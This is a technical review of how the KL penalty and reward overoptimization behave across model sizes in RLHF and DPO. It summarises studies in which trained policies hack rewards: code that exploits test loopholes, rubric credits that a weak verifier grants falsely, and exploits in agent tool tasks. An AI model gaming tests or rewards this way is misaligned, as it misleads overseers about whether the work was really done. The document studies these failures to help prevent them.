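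Liu and colleagues also improved their reward models without enlarging or retraining them. These models compute a score as a weighted sum of the numbers in their last hidden layer. The researchers took pairs on which a model preferred the flawed response, averaged the difference between the two responses' hidden layers, and made the weights less sensitive to that direction. They repeated this for the three or four types of professional flaw on which each model did worst. Accuracy on those types rose by 21 points on average, and general accuracy mostly held up. Such an edit might lower b as much as a larger model would, but Liu and colleagues did not train any policies with the edited models, so its effect on the best KL budget is unknown.

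## Whether larger policies exploit a reward more

The argument that restraint gains value with scale assumes that a more capable policy finds more of the flaws in a given reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted, and overoptimization is one form of it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes a strong version of this claim: as models grow and training intensifies, they go through "a critical phase transition" and begin to learn more than isolated tricks. Researchers can test the assumption by holding the reward fixed and enlarging only the policy. Larger policies hacked the reward more in some experiments, but less or about as much in others.

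### Two policies against one reward model

Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and saw similar results. Gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both policies, although the team had expected the larger one to overoptimize sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. Its KL divergence was also lower after a given number of training steps.

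Both overoptimization laws place the peak in gold reward at a KL distance that depends only on the ratio a/b. If the laws hold for both policies, peaks at the same distance imply the same ratio, and the larger policy's smaller gain means that its a and b are smaller by the same factor. Its gold reward curve is then a scaled-down copy of the smaller policy's, so it loses less gold reward from the same overshoot. A developer who enlarges only the policy should therefore keep the old KL budget and expect the benefit of restraint, measured in gold reward, to fall along with the gain.

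A comparison of two policy sizes that differ by a factor of five cannot distinguish a flat trend from one that rises slowly or begins only above 6 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a trend. They tentatively suggest that a larger policy models the human demonstrations from supervised fine-tuning more accurately, which gives it a better start without making it optimize the reward any harder. This explanation would be less convincing for a policy that has already been through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

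### Smaller gains up to 200 billion parameters

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) extended the range of policy sizes to 200 billion parameters. They trained GLM policies with a fixed reward model and measured the improvement on three benchmarks of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one.

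Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model caused the decline. A stronger policy could also have less room to improve, because it already answers more of the questions correctly and the remaining ones are harder to judge. Neither explanation requires the larger policy to hack more, and the study doesn't include gold-reward curves by policy size, which would show where each policy peaked. In long runs with the 9-billion-parameter policy, the proxy reward kept rising while most reasoning scores improved early and then levelled off. Those scores didn't collapse, so the extra training mostly wasted computation.

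A side effect such as lost knowledge could also cancel the smaller gain more easily. If it lowered both scores by two points, the 9-billion policy would still score higher than before training, but the 200-billion policy would score slightly lower.

Later work suggests that the training recipe is partly responsible for the small gains. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using a small model to select training prompts. A much larger policy trained on these prompts clearly outperformed one of the same size trained with the standard recipe. The comparison doesn't vary policy size, so it doesn't overturn Hou and colleagues' finding that larger policies gain less from a given recipe.

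### Several policy sizes against one flawed reward

Three studies from 2026 measured hacking directly, each with several sizes of policy and the same reward for all of them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that hacking grew at about the same rate in policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria. A language model called the verifier decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share it credits. The researchers trained on medical questions with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit, and counted a credit as false if three frontier models from different companies all rejected it. About 39% of new credits were false at the first check. By the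 end of training, that share had risen by about 25 percentage points at every size.

Although these rates were equal, the scores differed. All three policies ended with similar proxy rewards, but the larger ones scored higher with the three checking models, so their gap between proxy and stricter score was narrower. The stricter score peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one, and step 400, the last checkpoint, for the 32-billion one. Picking the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward lowered the stricter score by at most 1.81% at any size.

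By that measure, early stopping would have helped little, and it would have helped the largest policy no more than the others. The harm from training longer looks larger on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, where the 7-billion-parameter policy lost a quarter of its gain between steps 200 and 450, but the researchers ran that test only at this size. A better verifier made far more difference than policy size. With a strong one, the 7-billion-parameter policy's share of false credits stayed between 15% and 21%. Each size had a single run, and all runs used a KL strength β of 0.01, so the study cannot show whether the best β changes with size.

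In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found that hacking rose steeply with policy size. Their policies earned reward for writing programs that passed an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes, while a complete set supplied the gold score. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and under 10% on the complete ones. By the end of training, hacks made up 8% of the programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion.

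The researchers also showed each trained model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether the program solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how the hack worked. The models answered all three questions well for 10%, 62% and 78% of the hacks, in the same order of size. Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, since visible hacking appeared only in models that could also explain the gap between the tests and the task.

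The difference between the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models is large, and base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from two other families hacked about as often as the 7-billion model. The difference between 7 and 14 billion is less certain because the 7-billion figures match those reported for a base model, whereas the main 14-billion experiments used an instruction-tuned one. Instruction tuning alone raised the 7-billion model's score on the three questions from 62% to 74%.

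Here the benefit of restraint grows with policy size. The 14-billion-parameter policy's pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12% as its pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. Stopping training at the peak would have avoided that 37-point drop. At 1.5 billion parameters, there was little hacking to prevent. Restraint also helps more before the policy discovers an exploit than afterwards. When the researchers switched a hacking policy to the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but after they restored the flawed tests, frequent hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

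*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend with policies of 2 to 32 billion parameters. The policies answered questions about images, including some questions they were supposed to refuse. One reward scored only the form of a response and scored refusals too highly. Another also compared the answer with a reference answer. A 235-billion-parameter model then judged which responses were hacks.

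| Policy size (billions of parameters) | Hacking, reward for form only | Hacking, reward that also checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Under the form-only reward, harm nearly stops declining once policies exceed 8 billion parameters. At 32 billion, 54.9% of the policy's responses were still worse than those of the supervised model it started from. In this setting, a larger policy therefore leaves less harm for restraint to prevent, but still a good deal.

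The effect of policy size also depends on the reinforcement-learning algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues rewarded one fixed refusal phrase and penalized everything else. As the policy grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO but stayed at 67% to 68% with RLOO.

### Stronger coding agents, smaller gaps

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied finished models without training them on the reward. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task has a written specification, visible tests that check features one at a time, and held-out tests that check the same features in combination. Coding agents wrote a program, then ran the visible tests and revised the program over many rounds.

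Nearly every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied much more. The gap between the two was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Even the strongest models had some gap, and more rounds of revision did not reliably close it. The gap at the 90th percentile of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

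Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. But an agent that fails to make its features work together can produce the same gap without gaming the tests, so part of the trend may simply reflect differences in programming skill. The agents revise their code without a KL penalty, so the result is only indirect evidence about regularizers. It does suggest that task length deserves as much attention as policy size.

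### Whether an exploit is within reach, and whether the policy needs it

These findings are compatible if a policy hacks its reward only when it can find an exploit and the exploit earns more reward than an honest attempt. A larger policy finds more exploits, but it needs fewer of them because its honest attempts earn more reward.

The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective contains both conditions. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing a set of tests and 0 for failing. On a prompt that the policy can solve, a correct program and an exploit both receive 1, so training doesn't change the odds of one relative to the other. On a prompt that it cannot solve, only the exploit receives a reward of 1, and the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of using it by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, if the reference model produces the exploit once in a million responses to such prompts, the trained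 policy uses it about 2% of the time. If the reference model produces it once in ten thousand responses, the trained policy uses it 69% of the time.

Beigi and colleagues' smallest policy apparently could not find or use the loopholes. In SpecBench, nearly every agent could satisfy the visible tests, but the stronger ones could also build the working program. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak verifier often credited answers that met only part of a criterion or merely touched on its topic. Policies of all three sizes could write such answers, which may be why their rates of false credit were so similar.

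In an experiment from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a word game with a planted shortcut ten times in a row, remembering the earlier games. Three models often needed several games to find the shortcut, then used it almost every time. Two others never used it, possibly because they couldn't find it.

The clearest evidence on whether models exploit more when an honest solution takes more work comes from Thaman (2026). *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks with tools, such as cleaning data and searching logs. Harder versions of the tasks raised the median length of an honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23 but left the available shortcuts unchanged. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder versions.

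In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two of the models that learned to cheat during training began cheating when their true reward stopped rising, as one would expect if policies turn to exploits once honest progress stalls. In two others, the true reward dropped when cheating began, which the cheating itself could have caused. All the models hacked less often on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, which the researchers attribute to the exploits being harder to carry out. Harder tasks can therefore reduce hacking if they make the exploit too difficult for the model.

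The idea that abler policies cheat less because they have less need to applies less well to preference tuning than to programming. A test suite has a maximum score, and a policy that reaches it with correct code gains nothing by cheating. A reward model usually has no such ceiling, so a policy that already writes good answers can still raise its score by exploiting a flaw. Similarly, under Yao and colleagues' form-only reward, refusing earned a high reward even when the policy knew the answer, so greater ability alone doesn't explain why hacking fell with size there. The larger policies may have changed less in the same amount of training, as Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter policy did.

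Exploits can also spread to prompts that don't call for them, because a real policy generalizes across prompts, while the exact solution treats each one separately. As the 14-billion-parameter policy's pass rate on the complete tests fell from 49% to 12%, it stopped solving many problems of a kind it could solve earlier.

### Separating size from training

Two models of the same size can differ widely in how often they hack. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a 671-billion-parameter architecture and the same pretraining. DeepSeek turned V3 into an assistant mainly by supervised fine-tuning, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of evaluations and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four families of tasks.

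Size cannot explain this difference, but reinforcement learning isn't the only possible explanation. R1-Zero also skipped supervised fine-tuning, and Thaman calls the comparison observational for this kind of reason. Claude Opus 4.5, whose training combined reinforcement learning with other methods, used no exploits on the standard tasks, so the amount of reinforcement learning doesn't determine the hacking rate by itself either.

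It is also hard to infer the effect of scale from a ranking of released models, because companies change the size, data, reinforcement learning and safety training together, and many don't publish parameter counts. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note that organizations also use different test protocols, numbers of attempts and judges, which makes models hard to compare.

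This objection applies fully to the SpecBench trend, which uses knowledge scores as a proxy for capability and compares models from several companies. It applies less to the three studies that trained several sizes from one family on a single reward. But even those studies mostly started from models that the developer had already tuned, possibly with a different recipe for each size.

### What this implies for the strength of the penalty

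Policy size alone is a poor guide to how much restraint a run needs, because experiments that varied only the policy had mixed results. The benefit of restraint rose with policy size in Beigi and colleagues' programming tasks, showed no clear increase in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical tasks, and probably fell in Yao and colleagues' image questions and in Gao and colleagues' runs. Gao and colleagues' setting is the closest to ordinary preference tuning because it uses a reward model trained on comparisons, but it includes the fewest policy sizes.

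In the pass-or-fail example, a developer would instead have to know how often the reference model produces the exploit. To keep the exploit below 1% of responses on prompts that the policy cannot solve honestly, β must be at least 0.11 if the reference model produces it once in a million responses, and at least 0.22 if it does so once in ten thousand. If a larger reference model produces the exploit a hundred times as often, β must therefore be about twice as large.

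The stronger penalty also holds back rare honest solutions by the same factor. If a correct program and an exploit are equally rare under the reference model and earn the same reward, no value of β makes the program more likely than the exploit. The penalty helps most when the exploit is much rarer than the improvement the developer wants. Whether it becomes more useful with policy size depends on whether the probability of the exploit or of the improvement rises faster, which developers can estimate before training by sampling from reference models of several sizes.

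When good answers and exploits are about equally likely, fixing the reward works better than raising β. Thaman tightened the checks and restricted the agents' access to files. This cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success almost unchanged, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%.

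## The reference penalty in direct preference optimization at different model sizes

Increasing the size of a DPO model enlarges both the policy and the implicit reward model, because they are the same network. In the main experiment across model sizes, the largest model degraded the least when the penalty was weak. The strength of this result as evidence about the penalty depends on how β works in DPO, where training never computes a KL divergence.

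### How β acts through the loss

Unlike a policy in reinforcement learning, a DPO policy writes nothing during training. The reference model enters only through the probabilities it gives to the two recorded responses, and the loss on a comparison depends on a single number:

Δ = log[ π(y⁺ | x)/ref(y⁺ | x) ] − log[ π(y⁻ | x)/ref(y⁻ | x) ]

This is the amount, in nats, by which training has shifted the odds towards the preferred response. The loss is −log σ(βΔ), and its slope pushes Δ upwards with a strength of

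β × σ(−βΔ)

At the start, Δ is 0 and the second factor is 0.5. The factor shrinks as Δ grows, and this is the only restraint in the loss. It shrinks sooner when β is large. At a Δ of 20 nats, it is 0.12 for β = 0.1 but still 0.45 for β = 0.01.

It works when judges disagree. If a share p of judges prefers y⁺ and the data include all their votes, the average loss is lowest at

Δ = log( p/(1 − p) ) / β

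This value is finite for any p below 1, but it grows without limit as the judges approach agreement. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when p is 1, the best policy never writes the rejected response, however large β is. An observed p of 1 is common in small samples. If four in five people prefer a response, three judges will all choose it about half the time, and a single label always gives the chosen response an observed p of 1.

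The classic method, which trains a separate reward model, is partly protected by accident. Unanimous labels should drive the gaps between the reward model's scores to infinity too, but in practice developers regularize the model and its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model.

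The loss also places no direct limit on responses missing from the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* illustrates this with a prompt that has three possible responses, A, B and C. One judge prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody rates C. If the reference model writes all three equally often, the loss is lowest whenever the policy gives A and B equal probability. The reference model meets this condition, but so does a policy that writes C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each. That policy has a KL divergence of about 1 nat from the reference model, yet the two have the same DPO loss at every β. An explicit KL penalty would penalize the drift towards C, because it averages over the responses the policy writes.

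### A finite target instead of a fading push

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

loss = ( Δ − 1/(2β) )²

Past the target of 1/(2β), a larger Δ raises the loss, so the policy has a reason to stop even when every label agrees. With mixed votes the best Δ is (2p − 1)/(2β). At β = 0.1, the two losses lead to very different values of Δ, in nats:

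| Share of judges who prefer y⁺ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

If the reference model writes two responses equally often and every judge prefers the first, the best policy under IPO writes the first response 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1. Under DPO, the best policy writes it 100% of the time at both settings. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found the same difference when they trained tiny policies with three possible responses, but they left language models to later work.

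*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) places DPO and IPO in one family of losses that depend on βΔ, and shows that the shape of the loss at large Δ determines how strongly it restrains the policy. As Δ grows, DPO's logistic loss keeps falling slightly, the hinge loss of a third method, SLiC, goes flat at Δ = 1/β, and IPO's squared loss eventually rises again. When Tang and colleagues tuned β separately for each loss, the methods reached similar trade-offs between performance and regularization, though at different values of β. If IPO drifts less than DPO at the same β, this may be only because that value restrains the policy more in IPO.

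Tighter restraint doesn't guarantee a better model either. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) reproduces AlpacaEval 2 results from the SimPO experiments, with win rates corrected for response length. IPO scored 20.3% against DPO's 26.8% on a 7-billion-parameter model, and 35.6% against 40.3% on an 8-billion-parameter model.

Other researchers have kept the comparison format but changed the measure of distance. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes χ²-divergence as restraining the policy more aggressively than KL divergence and reducing overoptimization. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/ref, while χ²-divergence averages π/ref minus 1. A response that the policy writes a thousand times as often as the reference model therefore counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the χ² average.

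### Three sizes of Pythia

The most direct evidence on size comes from the main experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models built for comparisons across scale, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model to summarize Reddit posts, then trained it on about 92,000 comparisons between summaries. They repeated the second step with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each, for 63 combinations of size, loss and strength. Each run made one pass through the data. GPT-4 scored each policy by comparing its summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's summaries, showing each pair in random order.

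All three methods overoptimized, even though none used a separate reward model. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With a small β, most runs reached their best win rate after a quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. Stopping early can therefore matter as much as choosing β. Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning, with the win rate in place of the gold reward, fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as the law, so these results aren't enough to choose between them.

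With all three losses, the 1-billion-parameter model ended much further from its reference model than the larger models did at the same β. It also had low win rates and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to decline, and with IPO its divergence stayed well controlled and it hardly declined.

What the models learn from the comparisons may be part of the explanation. The researchers regressed each policy's log-ratio, log(π/ref), on response length, using responses the policy wrote to held-out prompts. Length explained far more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the other two. A weak model seems to pick up the simplest pattern that separates preferred from rejected summaries and apply it where it no longer holds. A model with more capacity can fit subtler patterns, which should make its implicit reward more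 reliable on responses unlike those in the training data.

In the same analysis, length explained more of the change at every model size when the KL budget was small. The researchers suggest that a tight budget, like a small model, leaves room only for simple features. If so, a stronger penalty (higher β) limits how far the policy moves but increases the share of that movement that is a response to length. However, the regression shows only the share of the change that length explains, and a large share of a small change may do little harm.

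The researchers added a length-discounting term to the loss for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but this did not solve the problem. The win rate still rose and then fell, and in part of the KL range the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. Length is evidently one of several features that a policy can overuse.

The experiment also rules out choosing β by how often the implicit reward ranks held-out pairs correctly. Developers can measure this accuracy without generating or judging any responses, but within each model size it had no discernible relationship with the win rate. Pooling the sizes under IPO produced a weak correlation because larger models had both higher accuracy and better summaries.

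### Which measure of value shrinks

The Pythia results show most clearly that sensitivity to a β that is too small shrinks with model size. Such a β harms the 1-billion-parameter model a great deal and the 6.9-billion-parameter model less. Sensitivity to a β that is too large could change differently, since a more capable model may have more to gain from training and so may lose more when the penalty restricts it.

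The penalty's benefit probably shrinks with model size too, but the experiment can't measure this directly because every run includes the penalty. The closest substitute is the run with the smallest β. If the largest model does almost as well there as at its best setting, a stronger penalty helps it little. This seems true for IPO at 6.9 billion parameters over the range tested, though even the smallest β gives IPO a finite target.

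The best penalty strength, β, also seems to fall as models get larger. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted further from the reference model at each β, and its win rate began to fall sooner. Both are reasons to give it a larger β. This is an inference, because the main curves plot win rate against divergence, not β.

These trends agree with what happens when researchers enlarge a separate reward model, which also lets the policy move further before quality falls. They look less like the effect of enlarging the policy alone, since Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at nearly the same divergence when they shared a reward model. A larger DPO model most likely tolerates a weak penalty because its implicit reward is better. But the three Pythia models also used the same learning rate, which may have suited one size more than another, and the largest is only about seven times the size of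 the smallest.

### Overoptimization at 35 billion parameters

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested a much larger model. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings of each method's main coefficient. One of their two datasets was UltraFeedback, with 62,600 comparisons. They then used a reward model to score their models' responses to 433 prompts against those of other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and converted the score gaps into win probabilities.

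Shi and colleagues tracked the probability that the policy gave to preferred responses in held-out data, rather than KL divergence. Win probability peaked at intermediate values of both this probability and the gap between preferred and rejected responses. A curve fit the results better than a straight line, with 24% less error at 7 billion parameters and 26% less at 35 billion.

Overoptimization therefore still occurs at 35 billion parameters. The similar percentages measure how well a bent curve fits, not how far the win probability fell, so they don't show that overoptimization hurt both models equally. The study also doesn't compare the best β at the two sizes. Its learning rates were ten to twenty times those of the Pythia runs, and it used a different optimizer and a smaller batch, so even a robust model may have had enough training to pass its peak.

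Shi and colleagues found a warning sign that developers can use without knowing the right KL budget. They measured the entropy, or evenness, of the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens. Under DPO and IPO, this entropy first rose as the policy became more varied, then fell as the policy began to favour tokens that people do not prefer. The turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. Under the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising, and the warning sign was a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens.

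A search found no tests from 2025 or 2026 that track DPO's overoptimization across model sizes above 7 billion parameters. Mahadik and colleagues tested a grid of DPO settings on models of up to 14 billion parameters, but they studied whether settings transfer between sizes. The claim that DPO needs less restraint in models with hundreds of billions of parameters extrapolates from the Pythia runs, and the 35-billion result is a reason to doubt that the need disappears.

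### Why β also changes the step size

Another difficulty with experiments that vary β at a fixed learning rate is that β appears twice in the push on Δ, which is β × σ(−βΔ). Inside σ, β determines how soon the push fades, which is what developers mean when they call β the strength of the penalty. In front, it multiplies the whole gradient, as the learning rate does. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that the two roles can work against each other, because a smaller β permits more drift but also slows the training that would produce it.

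The effect is plainest under stochastic gradient descent, where each update is the gradient times the learning rate. Suppose training on a pair effectively ends when the push falls below some threshold τ. Setting β × σ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives the final shift:

Δ = (1/β) × log( β/τ − 1 )

If β is 2τ or less, the push away from the reference model is too weak from the start, and the policy never moves. The shift is greatest when β is about 4.6τ, and at 100τ it is about a sixth as large. Lowering β to weaken the penalty can therefore leave the policy closer to the reference model.

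In Kruzhilov's experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the final KL divergence rose from 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, as the usual interpretation predicts, but fell again at still smaller values of β. The first gradients of training were proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range.

Loss curves can look the same despite such differences because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. Kruzhilov compared a run at β = 0.01 with one at β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 points. A developer choosing β by the lowest loss would have had no reason to prefer either run.

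Most language-model training uses Adam or a similar optimizer, which largely removes this confusion. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a constant factor such as β cancels. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation is almost complete for β between 0.01 and 0.2 and fails only at values far smaller than developers normally use. The Pythia runs used RMSProp, which rescales gradients similarly, so the front factor probably did not distort their comparison of penalty strengths.

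Even with Adam, a small β may barely affect where training ends. At β = 0.01, the fading factor drops only from 0.5 to 0.45 by the time Δ reaches 20 nats. If training stops around there, the learning rate and the number of steps determine most of the drift. A larger model that shifts its probabilities faster per step would reach the range where β matters sooner, and a researcher who sweeps β at only one learning rate could mistake this for a change in how strong the penalty should be. Varying β and the learning rate together, as Mahadik and colleagues did, makes this mistake less likely.

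Comparisons between DPO and IPO have a similar problem, because published forms of the IPO loss differ by a constant factor or in the meaning of β. At the start of training, the squared loss above gives a push of 1/β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own algorithm multiplies that loss by β, so the push is 1 for every β. The Pythia study and Tang and colleagues use (βΔ − 1)², which gives a push of 2β and doubles the target to 1/β. Two teams that report IPO at β = 0.1 may therefore have trained towards different targets and, under plain gradient descent, at very different speeds.

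To fix this, Kruzhilov divides the DPO loss by β and subtracts a constant. For any positive β, this leaves the best policy unchanged, but the push becomes σ(−βΔ), which starts at 0.5 whatever β is. Unlike ordinary DPO, the rescaled loss also has a meaningful limit at β = 0, where the loss is −Δ/2 and the push never fades. Researchers could therefore measure the penalty's benefit at each model size by comparing training at the best β with training without the penalty. Kruzhilov tried β = 0 and found training less stable than at any positive value. All of these experiments used models of 4 billion parameters or fewer and updated only small added matrices (LoRA), so they don't show how the benefit changes with scale.

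### Setting β for each comparison

A single β applies equally to clear and doubtful preferences. Lee and colleagues' method, ε-DPO, adjusts β separately for each comparison during training. Here ε is the size of the adjustment, not the label smoothing rate. At each step, the method estimates how the policy would order the two responses if β had been slightly smaller or larger.

Training extra models to find out would be too expensive, so Lee and colleagues approximate them from the two models that DPO already runs. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. To imitate a smaller β, the method extrapolates from the reference model's logits through the policy's and a little beyond. To imitate a larger β, it moves the policy's logits slightly back towards the reference model's. It then applies one of three rules:

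- If the preferred response's lead over the rejected one grows with the smaller β and shrinks with the larger, this comparison gets the smaller value, β/(1 + ε).
- If the lead shrinks with the smaller β and grows with the larger, it gets the larger value, β/(1 − ε).
- Otherwise β stays as it is.

The average over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step, so the overall strength can drift during training as well.

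Lee and colleagues found that the comparisons that qualify for a larger β tend to be those on which the policy is least confident. Because β also multiplies the gradient, these comparisons then have more influence on the policy's updates, at least at first. Adam doesn't cancel this effect, since it rescales the whole batch's gradient without changing the comparisons' relative weights. The method therefore changes how much the policy learns from each comparison as well as how closely it stays to the reference model. An earlier method, β-DPO, instead raises β where the implicit reward gap is already large, on the theory that such pairs carry little useful information.

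On AlpacaEval 2, again corrected for length, ε-DPO raised the win rate from DPO's 26.8% to 35.6% on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 40.3% to 46.4% on the 8-billion Llama 3 model. The gains on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, were smaller, at 0.9 points for Mistral and 4.1 for Llama 3. β-DPO reached 43.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with the same Llama model, so both ways of varying β beat a fixed value in that test, even though they differ in which comparisons they restrain more.

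Lee and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with four starting values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. The best win rate with ε-DPO was higher than with DPO, and ε-DPO made better use of a given KL budget than TR-DPO, a method that periodically updates the reference model. The three models in these experiments come from different families and the smallest had different training data, so the results can't establish a trend with size. If ε-DPO corrects a poor starting β, developers would have less need to retune β for each model size. Testing that would require several sizes from one family, all starting from the same β.

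## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning: ablations and published settings by model size

Reinforcement learning, unlike DPO, has a clean setting for "no penalty". A developer can set β to zero, leave everything else unchanged and measure the penalty's effect. Few teams have done this at more than one model size. Where they have, the penalty's value depended more on the kind of reward than on the number of parameters.

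### A penalty that worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several strengths of KL penalty. With a strong penalty, the KL divergence levelled off during training, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same whatever the penalty. Stopping the unpenalized run at the right moment would therefore have given the same result as using a penalty.

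The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence. This follows from the objective, because a policy that maximizes r − β × KL must have the highest proxy reward of all policies with the same divergence. Training without a penalty makes some changes that increase divergence without increasing proxy reward, and the penalty discourages those changes. In this experiment, though, the penalty produced no measurable gain in gold reward. It only widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, which is why Gao and colleagues left it out of their other runs.

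They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they tested only one policy size. The comparison also assumes that the developer knows when to stop, which in practice requires a trustworthy measure of quality during the run, such as fresh human ratings. A penalized run settles at some divergence on its own, so the penalty can be useful even if it is no better than perfect early stopping. But the developer still has to choose β, and a value that stops a small model at the right divergence may stop a large one too early or too late.

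### What limiting divergence can do about a flawed reward

A penalty can limit the damage from a flawed reward model, but it cannot repair the model. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an inequality that separates the two. For a given prompt, let h(y) be the size of the reward model's error on response y. Then for every positive number λ,

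average of h under the policy ≤ (1/λ) × ( KL(π ‖ ref) + log[ average of exp(λh) under the reference model ] )

Changing the KL coefficient β affects only the first term of the bound, because the second depends only on the reward model and the reference model. When the divergence is zero, the tightest version of the bound equals the reward model's average error on the reference model's responses.

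Suppose a reward model is wrong on only one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses, and is off by 5 points on each of those. With the best choice of λ, the inequality limits the average error to 0.78 points for a policy 1 nat from the reference model. Cutting the KL budget to 0.1 nats lowers this limit to 0.11 points, while making the errors a hundred times rarer, with the budget still at 1 nat, lowers it only to 0.48.

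The smaller budget also limits improvement, although it looks like the better remedy. In the idealized setting of Aouad and colleagues, the largest possible gain is proportional to the square root of the budget, so the same cut removes about two-thirds of that gain. Making errors rarer does not reduce the potential gain. The inequality describes the worst case, in which the policy moves only towards the misjudged responses.

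Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should correct the reward instead of restricting the policy. Their method considers a range of plausible rewards around the learned one and looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to the best policy for each reward. The range widens as the policy drifts, so the method uses KL divergence to decide how far to distrust the reward model rather than to penalize the policy. It reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

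### The penalty's benefit at three model sizes

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) measured the penalty's benefit most directly, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 policies of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They used GPT-4.1 Nano both to provide preferences for the reward models and to judge how often each final policy beat reference responses. They tuned β separately at each size and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training.

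| Win rate | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, best β | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
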